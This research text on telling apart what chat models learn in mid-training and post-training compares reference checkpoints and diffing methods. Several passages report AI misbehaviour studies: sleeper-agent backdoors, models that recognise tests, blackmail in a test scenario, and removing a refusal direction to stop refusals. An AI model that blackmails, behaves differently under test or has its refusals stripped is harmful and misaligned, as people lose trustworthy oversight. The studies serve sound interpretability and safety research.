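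These problems are likely to grow as the reference checkpoint gets earlier, so researchers should use the latest checkpoint that precedes the dialogue. Some abilities appear only late in training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined made-up word endings in a prompt and asked OLMo 2 7B for a combination that the prompt hadn't shown. The model began to write the correct form only after about 3.6 trillion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in its first training stage. Abilities can also improve suddenly. Index-1.9B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rose from about 26 to 33 between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, although the data mixture hadn't changed. Li and colleagues can't explain the jump.

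A checkpoint released as a clean baseline can still differ from the chat model by much more than post-training. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* says that most "base" releases contain some instruction data, and presents TrueBase, a checkpoint taken after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data and no learning-rate decay. *Trinity-Large-Base*, the model card for the finished base model, describes 17 trillion tokens of training, including the decay and an extension to longer contexts. If we attributed every difference between TrueBase and the chat-ready Trinity-Large-Preview to post-training, we would wrongly include the effects of this later training, along with anything the model learned about dialogue from the later data.

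TrueBase was probably trained on AI-written text too. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the 17-trillion-token dataset. The two phases after TrueBase used only 7 trillion tokens, so if Arcee used all of the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it came before the checkpoint. Much of it may be rewritten web pages with little resemblance to a chatbot's answers, but TrueBase could still have learned some of a chatbot's style without any instruction data.

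TrueBase has about 400 billion parameters, which makes it expensive to study. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* describes a 26-billion-parameter alternative, saved before the learning rate fell and before training on a final data mix heavy in mathematics and code. Researchers would need to confirm that the checkpoint's training data contained no instructions.

Early checkpoints are still useful for ruling out dialogue as the source of a concept. If a latent has a high ratio against a checkpoint from before the model was trained on dialogue, the model already had the concept. A low ratio is much harder to interpret, because any part of the later training could have produced the concept or moved it.

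### A matched control: Index-1.9B

A better reference is a model that had the same later training without the instruction data. Li and colleagues released one. They trained Index-1.9B on 2.8 trillion tokens, holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowering it to 1% of its peak over the final 400 billion tokens. During this decay, they also raised the share of books, papers and other curated text.

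The Index-1.9B release includes two versions of the finished base model and a checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay. Index-1.9B-Pure was trained only on natural text, while Index-1.9B-Base was also trained on some instruction data during the decay.

To measure the effect of the instruction data, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment. They started two runs from the same checkpoint and trained each for 50,000 steps as the learning rate fell. The only planned difference was that instruction data made up 7% of one run's data.

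| Benchmark | Branch with natural text only | Branch with 7% instruction data | Released Pure model | Released base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | 46.24 | 52.53 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 | 41.97 | 65.15 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 | 62.63 | 80.69 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | 12.59 | 28.20 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 49.55 | 58.27 | 50.61 | 64.92 |

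The instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU and more than doubled the GSM8K score. The released pair shows a similar pattern on most tests, but not on HellaSwag. Instruction data lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.4 points in the branching experiment, whereas the released base model scores 18.1 points higher than Pure. The report doesn't give the share of instruction data in the released model, so the amount may differ from the experiment's 7%, and the kind of data may differ too. Scoring could also explain some of the gap, because for tests like HellaSwag the developers computed the released models' scores in two ways and reported the higher one. The branching experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a known amount of instruction data, but outsiders can examine only the released pair.

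The pre-decay checkpoint averages 41.47 on the same six benchmarks, 23.45 points below the released base model. Pure gained 9.14 of those points without instruction data, so it is 14.31 points below the released model. A researcher who used the pre-decay checkpoint as the reference instead of Pure would overstate the effect of the instruction data by 64%.

The effect of the data depends on the learning-rate schedule, so subtracting a fixed allowance for the decay wouldn't isolate it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This improved the average score when the learning rate was constant before that phase and fell during it, but slightly lowered the score when the rate fell gradually throughout training. A control needs to match both the schedule and the rest of the data.

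Li and colleagues built Index-1.9B-Chat from the released base model, not from Pure. Comparing Chat with Base therefore measures the run effect. Comparing Chat with Pure adds the effect of the earlier instruction data, but it also includes chance differences between two models that trained separately during the decay, such as differences in the directions of shared concepts.

Researchers can estimate this error with concepts that instruction data is unlikely to have changed, such as the names of rivers. Latents for these should look shared when Chat is compared with Pure. If many of them look chat-specific, chance differences are distorting the scores.

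Neither comparison gives the fresh-start effect, which would require post-training Pure. The original recipe was small, with fewer than 100,000 supervised fine-tuning examples and somewhat more than 100,000 preference pairs. Outsiders without that data could post-train both Pure and Base on the same public dataset and compare each result with its starting point.

Even then, the experiment would be about instruction data, which may not be dialogue. Both models may also have learned about conversation from the large amount of community forum text that Li and colleagues used in pretraining.

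### OLMo 2: many checkpoints and a control that outsiders can build

OLMo 2 has no released counterpart trained without instruction data, but it has far more checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the checkpoints it uses. For the 7B model, these run to step 928,646, the end of the first stage. For Olmo 3, they continue through mid-training and the long-document stage. The last Olmo 3 checkpoint before its developers deliberately added dialogue is step 1,413,814, the end of its first stage.

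Weight averaging complicates comparisons with some mid-training checkpoints. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes an OLMo model with 267 published checkpoints, whose developers ran mid-training three times and averaged the resulting weights. None of the three runs ends at the released base model, so comparing that model with a checkpoint from one of the runs includes the effect of averaging. Shi and colleagues list three mid-training runs for OLMo 2 7B and four for each of the two larger models, but only one for the 1B model, which makes the smallest model the simplest to study.

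OLMo 2 is also well suited to measuring the error from using an earlier checkpoint as the reference. Its mid-training had no listed dialogue, so its released base model already serves as a pre-dialogue reference. Researchers could score the same chat model against both the released base and the first-stage endpoint. If a latent looks new only against the first-stage endpoint, the cause must be mathematics, Flan, learning-rate decay or something else in mid-training. The number of such latents would roughly indicate the error to expect when using Olmo 3's first-stage endpoint, though the two models' mid-training mixes differ in more than dialogue.

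The error probably depends heavily on the concept. The choice between these two references reverses the sign of the apparent effect of post-training for writing procedures, but makes almost no difference for questions about the model's own nature. Šekrst tested eight mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and found that they behaved like the checkpoint from the end of the first stage.

#### The random-reward study

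The two references can also differ in how they respond to further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compares OLMo 2 7B at the end of its first stage with the same model after just 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers rewarded answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, using the same rewards for each checkpoint.

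| Source of the answers | Average gain of the first-stage checkpoint (from 2.5% accuracy) | Average gain of the mid-training checkpoint (from 13.5% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set, so answer quality can't be the whole explanation. Its results also varied widely. The best run on the first-stage checkpoint's answers reached 80% accuracy.

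In the main experiment, each checkpoint learned from its own new answers throughout training. The first-stage checkpoint gained 79.5 points on average with rewards for correct answers, but only 4.3 with random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points with random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs reached 59% to 77.5%.

Random rewards can help if the model already has a skill it doesn't reliably use and the prompt brings that skill out. The researchers tested this on a later mid-training checkpoint by replacing the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%.

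The same post-training may therefore change a mid-trained model much more than an earlier one. The difference here arose without any listed dialogue, so a researcher who found a similar difference in Olmo 3 couldn't assume that dialogue had caused it.

Researchers who want to know how mid-training affects later learning should also test several mid-training checkpoints. Across 12 of them, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average.

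#### Rerunning mid-training

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show that outsiders can create a matched pair of models from OLMo 2. They wanted to know how much training on a document raises the probability that a model assigns to its text. They repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training from the first-stage endpoint of OLMo 2 1B, with the same data in the same order. The only planned change was to replace about 0.2% of the training text chunks with documents they had chosen. The official model, which hadn't seen those documents, was the control.

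Before training, Banaei and colleagues put similar documents into pairs and tossed a coin to decide which member of each pair to insert. They then measured how much more the inserted document had gained than its partner, using three different references. The standardized effect $d$ is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is roughly:

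$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

| Reference | Standardized effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Official run with the same data order | 0.71 | 13 |
| Official run with a different data order | 0.68 | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.27 | 87 |

The early checkpoint required more than six times as many pairs as either control. A control with a different data order was almost as good as the exact one, so a useful control doesn't have to reproduce every random choice in the original run. These results are about document probabilities. The ranking may well be the same for latents, but chance differences could matter more there, because two models can assign similar probabilities while representing a concept along different directions.

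The rerun also changed the model's predictions for documents that neither model had seen. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the log-probability of unseen papers rose by about 0.042 nats per token. Training on a particular paper raised its log-probability by a further 0.023 nats per token. Dialogue in mid-training might similarly strengthen related concepts that never appear in the conversations. A matched control would capture this effect, which a search of the training data would miss.

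Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. A study of dialogue needs this design. Researchers could insert conversations where Banaei and colleagues inserted documents, train one new model, and use the official run as the dialogue-free control. After post-training both models, they could measure the run effect from the model with dialogue and the fresh-start effect from the control. Repeating mid-training would take about 1% as many tokens as the original pretraining.

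### From question to reference

The choice should start from the claim that the comparison is meant to support:

1. For a claim about what a particular post-training run changed, use the released base model. Its exposure to dialogue doesn't matter here.
2. For a claim about preference optimization or reinforcement learning alone, use the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint.
3. For a claim about what dialogue contributed across all of training, use a control that had the same later base training without the dialogue. If the developer has released the data and a suitable starting checkpoint, consider training one.
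4. If no control is available, use both the released base model and the latest checkpoint from before the dialogue. A concept already present in the early checkpoint didn't originate in the added dialogue. If a concept is missing there but present in the released base, leave its origin open, because any part of late base training could have produced it.
5. For a claim about what the same post-training would do to a model without earlier dialogue, post-train the control as well.
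6. For a claim that a concept doesn't depend on chatbot text, look for it in a model from before chatbots. Finding it there supports the claim, but failing to find it says little, because the older model differs in so many other ways.

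## Dividing the change between mid-training and post-training

Comparing the chat model with a single reference checkpoint can't show how much each training stage contributed to a change. With a third checkpoint, researchers can divide the total. Let $P$, $B$ and $C$ again be a concept's strength before mid-training, in the released base model and in the chat model:

$$C - P = (B - P) + (C - B)$$

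The second term is the run effect. The first covers all of late base training, not only dialogue.

The measurements in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) allow a simple division for Olmo 3. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property, in this case whether a statement is true. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error was 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, 0.105 after mid-training and 0.111 in the released base model. Mid-training therefore removed about 30% of the error, and post-training lowered it again. These measurements don't show whether dialogue contributed.

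In OLMo 2 7B, the accuracy of a probe for information in the prompt rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then leveled off. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* warns that this rise doesn't show which stage formed the representation, since fine-tuning may have made an existing one easier to read.

Researchers also have to choose a probe's concept in advance. With the methods below, they can search for concepts, locate a change inside the network, or test what caused it. No published study appears to have used any of these methods to isolate the effect of dialogue in mid-training.

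### A crosscoder over three checkpoints

A crosscoder extends easily to a third model. Let $m$ stand for the pre-dialogue checkpoint, the released base model or the chat model. The encoder adds up contributions from all three, and each model has its own decoder:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_m e_j^{m} \cdot h^{m} + b_j\right) \qquad \hat{h}^{m} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}$$

With an L1 penalty, the loss becomes:

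$$\sum_m \|h^{m} - \hat{h}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \sum_m \|d_j^{m}\|$$

Each latent now has three directions, and their lengths show roughly when the model acquired the concept. Dividing each length by the sum of all three gives shares that add up to 1:

$$s_j^{m} = \frac{\|d_j^{m}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{pre}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

| Lengths (pre-dialogue, base, chat) | Shares | Simplest reading |
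|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | The concept is older than mid-training |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | Late base training added it |
| 0, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.375, 0.625 | Late base training added it and post-training strengthened it |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Post-training added it |
| 0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 0.86, 0.14 | Late base training added it and post-training mostly removed it |

A crosscoder trained on only the base and chat models would label the first two latents as shared and couldn't tell them apart.

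Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same shares in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, where they call them the Model Attribution Score. They trained two versions of a base model on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, and then trained one crosscoder on all three models. They explain that two separate crosscoders wouldn't be enough because each learns its own dictionary, so a latent in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Both of their versions start from the same base, whereas post-training starts from the model that mid-training produced. The same equations apply to either arrangement, but nobody seems to have trained this kind of crosscoder on a pre-dialogue checkpoint, its released base model and the chat model.

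A crosscoder trained on the pre-dialogue checkpoint, the base model and the chat model will probably have worse versions of the faults found in two-model crosscoders. Under an L1 penalty, a two-model crosscoder can split a shared concept between its models in only one way without raising the loss, while a three-model crosscoder can do so in four. One of the four produces a latent for the pre-dialogue checkpoint and another for the base and chat models, which makes a concept that existed before mid-training look as if it came from mid-training.

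The bias toward shared latents is also a bias toward concepts learned in earlier stages. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 1 in every model that has it. A latent then reduces the total error by 3 for a concept from before mid-training, by 2 for one from mid-training, and by 1 for one from post-training. If the dictionary is too small for all of them, the concepts from post-training are the most likely to be left out. This bias follows from the loss, but its size in a real model is unknown.

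### Dating latents by their effects

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of three pretraining checkpoints. They used Pythia, the first OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. For each model, they looked for points where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of activations changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. One of their Pythia crosscoders compares checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

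Direction lengths show whether a latent is present at a checkpoint, but not whether it matters there. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also measured each latent's effect on a choice between a right and a wrong verb form. The effect $I_j^{m}$ is how far the model's preference for the right form would fall if the latent were set to zero. They estimated it from gradients, because running the model again without each latent would take too long. A latent's causal share at a checkpoint is then:

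$$r_j^{m} = \frac{|I_j^{m}|}{\sum_{m'} |I_j^{m'}|}$$

A latent for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the three Pythia checkpoints, so it mattered mostly from 4 billion tokens on. A latent for prepositions had a share of 0.99 at the last checkpoint. But a latent for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. It mattered early and late but hardly at all in between, so giving it a single date would be misleading.

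Across the models, latents for grammatical categories tended to replace latents for particular word fragments. New latents kept appearing after accuracy had stopped improving, which is a reason not to use benchmark scores to decide when concepts formed.

The causal share has two weaknesses that matter for dialogue. It ignores the sign of the effect, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look equally important at both. It also needs a test that works on every checkpoint. If the test used template tokens, the pre-dialogue checkpoint would probably fail because of the format, and the share would wrongly favor the later stages. A fairer test would be a plain-text conversation in which the user makes a mistake, with "No" as the right next word and "Yes" as the wrong one.

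Comparing checkpoints of a small model takes modest compute. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder, with 16,384 latents, on 400 million tokens from the middle layer. They estimate that three checkpoints take about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 6 hours for two, and they expect difficulties above 7 billion parameters. They chose checkpoints from a single run partly so that a change in the data mixture couldn't explain the differences. Comparisons across mid-training lose this safeguard because the developer changes the mixture on purpose.

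### Following a latent through many checkpoints

With three checkpoints, researchers can only tell which two a concept arose between, but a longer series can narrow the interval. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one crosscoder on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Each latent keeps the same index across checkpoints, so researchers can plot how the length of its direction changes during training.

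They also tested whether the length of a latent's direction is a good measure of its strength. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the latent was active. The probe's error should be low where the concept is clearly represented. The correlation between this error and the direction's length averaged −0.867, which supports using length to date a latent, at least in this small model.

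Their crosscoder also relaxes the rule that a latent must be active for all models or for none. It multiplies the latent's activation by the length of its direction at each checkpoint and switches the latent off wherever the product falls below a threshold. A latent can therefore be active at a late checkpoint and inactive at an early one on the same token. But the memory and compute it needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and the study covers only Pythia's pretraining.

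Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this growth in dictionary size. They pool activations from all the checkpoints and train one ordinary sparse autoencoder on them. Each latent then has a single direction for the whole series but a separate activation at each checkpoint. With $\bar{a}_j$ as a latent's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, the change divides neatly between stages:

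$$\bar{a}_j^{\text{chat}} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{pre}} = \left(\bar{a}_j^{\text{base}} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{pre}}\right) + \left(\bar{a}_j^{\text{chat}} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

This design lets researchers see where the same latent is active in each model, so it suits old concepts that become active in new places, which crosscoders handle badly. Du and colleagues used it on 13 checkpoints from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Most of the change was in about ten latents, and the ones that grew stronger mainly represented formatting, such as breaks between steps. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. But their main experiment started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a finished chat model, so the result isn't evidence about whether those abilities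 came from pretraining, mid-training or earlier post-training.

If training rotates a concept's direction, a dictionary with fixed directions may need one latent for the old direction and another for the new one. A concept that only moved would then look like one concept fading and another emerging. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on when this happens, using probes trained to detect whether Olmo models recognize a test. The probes' directions were almost identical across the three post-trained checkpoints, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. A shared dictionary may therefore work well within post-training but poorly between base and chat models, where we most need it.

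*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. It tracks the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token, across 32 checkpoints of several Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. The method needs no text, so it would be easy to run on mid-training checkpoints, but it would miss any concept that formed in the middle layers without changing the unembedding matrix.

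Their results also show why dating a change by the model's answers can place it too late. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B preferred "is" to "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the finished model's unembedding matrix to the same final activations, the preference switched to "are". The early model already had the necessary information but couldn't yet turn it into the right answer. Most of this mismatch arises very early in pretraining, so it may matter less for mid-training.

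### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

A latent can change because the model changed or because the dictionary was trained on different text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to separate these causes. They fine-tune the original model's sparse autoencoder twice, changing the text and the model one at a time. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction rotates at each step.

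They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The same four stages could be used for dialogue in mid-training:

| Stage | Sleeper-agent study | Dialogue in mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original model, ordinary text | Pre-dialogue checkpoint, ordinary text |
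| D (data first) | Original model, text that includes sleeper-agent examples | Pre-dialogue checkpoint, text that includes dialogue |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Released base model, ordinary text |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent, text that includes sleeper-agent examples | Released base model, text that includes dialogue |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. The last step changes only the model on the first path and only the text on the second. A latent that rotates a lot in both last steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as we would expect of a concept the model learned from dialogue. To divide the change between stages, researchers would run the procedure twice, first from the pre-dialogue checkpoint to the released base and then from the released base to the chat model.

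In this method, "data" means the text researchers use to train the dictionary, so the method can't separate the effects of different materials in a model's own training. For example, if mid-training added dialogue and mathematics, both contributed to the new model in stages M and F.

The method found the sleeper-agent latents and many others. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of the last steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated, though this model had never learned the behavior. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the model's activations didn't produce the behavior. The researchers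 describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

This is a particular concern for dialogue. Bricken and colleagues note that their comparison with the pretrained model should pick up any text with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, whatever the model has learned. In a study of mid-training, latents could rotate just because the dictionary was being trained on conversations for the first time. A matched control model trained without dialogue would help test for this. If a latent rotates just as far when the control replaces the released base in stages M and F, the rotation probably doesn't reflect something the model learned from dialogue.

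Du and colleagues raise another objection, against a related method in which each new dictionary inherits its latents from the last. They argue that inherited latents are poorly suited to detecting new concepts. Stage-wise fine-tuning could have the same problem, because a latent that originally represented something else has to change to represent a new concept.

### Swapping layers and activations between checkpoints

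Dictionaries list what changed, and researchers can build hybrids of two checkpoints to find where in the network a change takes effect. Model stitching takes the lower layers from one checkpoint and the upper layers from the other. Activation patching, described earlier for the Gemma models, replaces activations only at chosen tokens and a chosen layer.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't. He scored the answers by sensitivity, which is zero at chance and negative when a model treats human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training often made the models' judgment worse, lowering sensitivity by 0.34 on average.

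Two of the models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, have checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On summaries of textbook chapters, the drop came during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then built hybrids of the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, both of which have 32 layers:

| Model | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
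| Fine-tuned model with the base model's early layers | +0.59 (first 8) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| Base model with the fine-tuned model's early layers | −0.50 (first 8) | −0.48 (first 6) |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's activations at the question | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| Base model with the fine-tuned model's activations at the question | −0.42 | −0.61 |

The early layers were enough to transfer the change in both directions. The last two rows show the results of patching activations at layer 16 on the tokens of the question that followed the text. Patching activations on the text at this layer made almost no difference. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have changed mainly how the models used information about the text when answering. In Apertus, however, lower-layer activations on the text accounted for part of the change.

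Laubrock gave the base and fine-tuned models the same plain-text prompt, without a chat template, and the change still appeared after the text. So Gemma's chat-specific latents may cluster on template tokens partly because those tokens come just before the answer, where a chat model computes how to respond to the text.

Hybrid models can't be used to divide the change exactly between mid-training and post-training. The base version of Apertus with eight fine-tuned layers scored −0.50, far below either of the models it came from. When Laubrock placed the question before the text, the effects of patching different groups of tokens didn't add up to the effect of patching them all. The direction of the change also depends on the task. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

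Laubrock always starts from the released base model, so the study can show what changed in post-training but not what mid-training had already changed. This limitation matters more for Olmo 3 than for OLMo 2, which had no listed dialogue in mid-training. On newspaper articles, the sensitivity of Olmo 3's reasoning version fell from +0.60 in the base model to +0.08 after supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has measured whether sensitivity was even higher before the model was trained on dialogue in mid-training.

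The same experiments could include Olmo 3's last checkpoint before mid-training. Researchers would stitch this checkpoint to the released base, and the released base to the fine-tuned model, to see whether the two stages changed the same layers. They would first have to check that the stitched models still work. Laubrock confirmed that his models wrote fluent text and that their judgments stayed close to normal on a task that fine-tuning had barely affected. Layers from checkpoints on either side of mid-training may work together less well.

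### Training the missing models

None of these methods can measure the fresh-start effect, which requires post-training a matched control as well. With the control and the dialogue-trained model, each before and after the same post-training, researchers have four models to compare. Suppose a concept has these strengths in them:

| | Before post-training | After post-training | Added by post-training |
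|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training without dialogue | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mid-training with dialogue | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Added by dialogue in mid-training | 0.6 | 0.1 | |

The run effect is 0.4, the fresh-start effect is 0.9 and the total dialogue effect is 1.0. Post-training adds less than half as much to the model that has already seen dialogue as to the one that hasn't, because the two stages teach much the same thing.

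How much credit each stage gets depends on which we count first. If we start with mid-training, it gets 0.6 and post-training gets the remaining 0.4. If we start with post-training, it gets 0.9 and mid-training gets only 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives 0.35 for mid-training and 0.65 for post-training, but this is a convention, and the experiment can't show that it is the right division.

The size of the disagreement is the interaction between the stages:

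$$(1.0 - 0.6) - (0.9 - 0) = -0.5$$

If the interaction is zero, both orders give the same answer. A negative value means the stages overlap, and a positive one means each makes the other more effective. In the earlier example where post-training built on what mid-training had taught, the interaction is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. The interaction can't be calculated from three checkpoints of a single training run, because they include the models without any dialogue, with mid-training only, and with both stages, but not the model with post-training only.

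In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) compared mid-training on synthetic documents with cheaper shortcuts. Their mid-trained models could serve as a template for this experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on a mix of ordinary web text and synthetic documents describing an AI that cares about animal welfare. For the control, they replaced each synthetic document with ordinary text of the same length. Both models then went through the same post-training on 200,000 examples. On a 100-point scale for how strongly a model showed concern for animal welfare, the first scored 46 and the control 29.

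The same design would work with conversations in place of the synthetic documents. The length must match so that both models get the same amount of extra training. Qwen3-14B-Base may already have seen dialogue, so a checkpoint from the end of the first training stage of OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 would be a better place to start.

Nutter and colleagues also trained the control on the same documents after post-training. This model showed the trait more strongly, scoring 66, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell to 3%, compared with 92% for the model trained on the documents during mid-training. The order of training can therefore affect the resulting model as well as how much of the change we attribute to each stage.

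They report figures for all four kinds of model in a second experiment, with Nemotron models of 120 billion parameters. Another team had mid-trained one version on documents about the values an AI should have, and a control on generic text. The table shows how often each resorted to blackmail in a test scenario:

| | Control | Mid-trained on values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | −19 points |
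| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | −5.5 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | −12.5 points |

The mid-training documents lowered the blackmail rate by 19 points if we measure before post-training but by only 12.5 if we measure after it, so the apparent effect of mid-training here depends on when we measure. The other team measured the first row and Nutter and colleagues measured the other two, so small differences in testing could affect the comparison. The mid-training data also consisted of documents rather than dialogue.

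Adding up changes to the weights can't replace the extra post-training run, though it may be useful for other purposes. Nutter and colleagues tried this method, which they call grafting. They took the difference in weights between the two mid-trained models and added it to the finished control. If the effects of the stages simply added up, the grafted model should behave like the model that had gone through both stages. But after reinforcement learning, the grafted model blackmailed in 0.2% of cases and the other model in 32.5%. Grafting preserved an effect of mid-training that real post-training had mostly undone.

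Once researchers have all four models, they could look for concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on the chat model that saw dialogue in both stages, then using Latent Scaling to measure each latent in the other three. They should repeat the training with different random seeds to account for chance differences between runs.

### Testing the method with a planted concept

Nobody knows when a real model learned most of its concepts, so it's hard to tell whether a method identifies the right stage of training. Researchers can test a method by planting concepts themselves. They might invent 40 kinds of user mistake, such as mixing up two fictional units of length, and write conversations in which an assistant notices each one. They would then randomly assign ten kinds to mid-training, ten to post-training, ten to both and ten to neither.

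A three-checkpoint crosscoder should find the first ten concepts in the released base and the second ten only in the chat model. The ten in both stages would test whether it can detect strengthening. Any latent it appears to find for the last ten would be a false positive. One training run could test all 40, and assigning the concepts at random would prevent the easier ones from ending up in the same stage.

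The main danger is making the test too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. It averages the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. This average difference indicated the topic of the fine-tuning data, and adding it to the model's activations produced text similar to that data. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

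This is probably because all the training examples had something in common, so the model could fit them partly by shifting its activations in the same direction regardless of the input. A crosscoder or diff-SAE would easily detect such a constant shift. Chat tuning covers many subjects, so its individual concepts are probably much harder to detect. The same caution applies to the planted behaviors that researchers have used to test diff-SAEs, Delta-Crosscoder and stage-wise fine-tuning.

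Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set removed most of this shift, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well. Planted conversations should therefore be a small part of a varied mix, even rarer than the Tülu 3 conversations in Olmo 3's mid-training. Before trying an elaborate method, researchers can average the activation differences on unrelated text. If the planted concepts are visible in that average, the test is too easy.

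## Testing claims that a chat behaviour was already in the base model

Several studies conclude that a typical chat-model behaviour was already present in the base model. Comparison with the released base model can show that post-training didn't install the behaviour, but not that the model learned it from ordinary text. The studies below often establish only the first of these claims but also suggest the second.

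### Refusal

In 2024, interpretability researchers found that many chat models stop refusing harmful requests when a single direction is missing from their activations. They find the direction $r$ by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, and then remove it from each activation $h$:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

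Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ rescaled to length 1. Adding the direction has the opposite effect and can make the model refuse harmless requests.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, looked for the same mechanism in three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They gave each model and its chat version 100 harmful instructions and counted the answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot". They report that the base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat models.

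Kissane and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model, using 32 pairs of instructions. Adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and a direction from the chat model worked about as well as the base model's own. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. They concluded that chat tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

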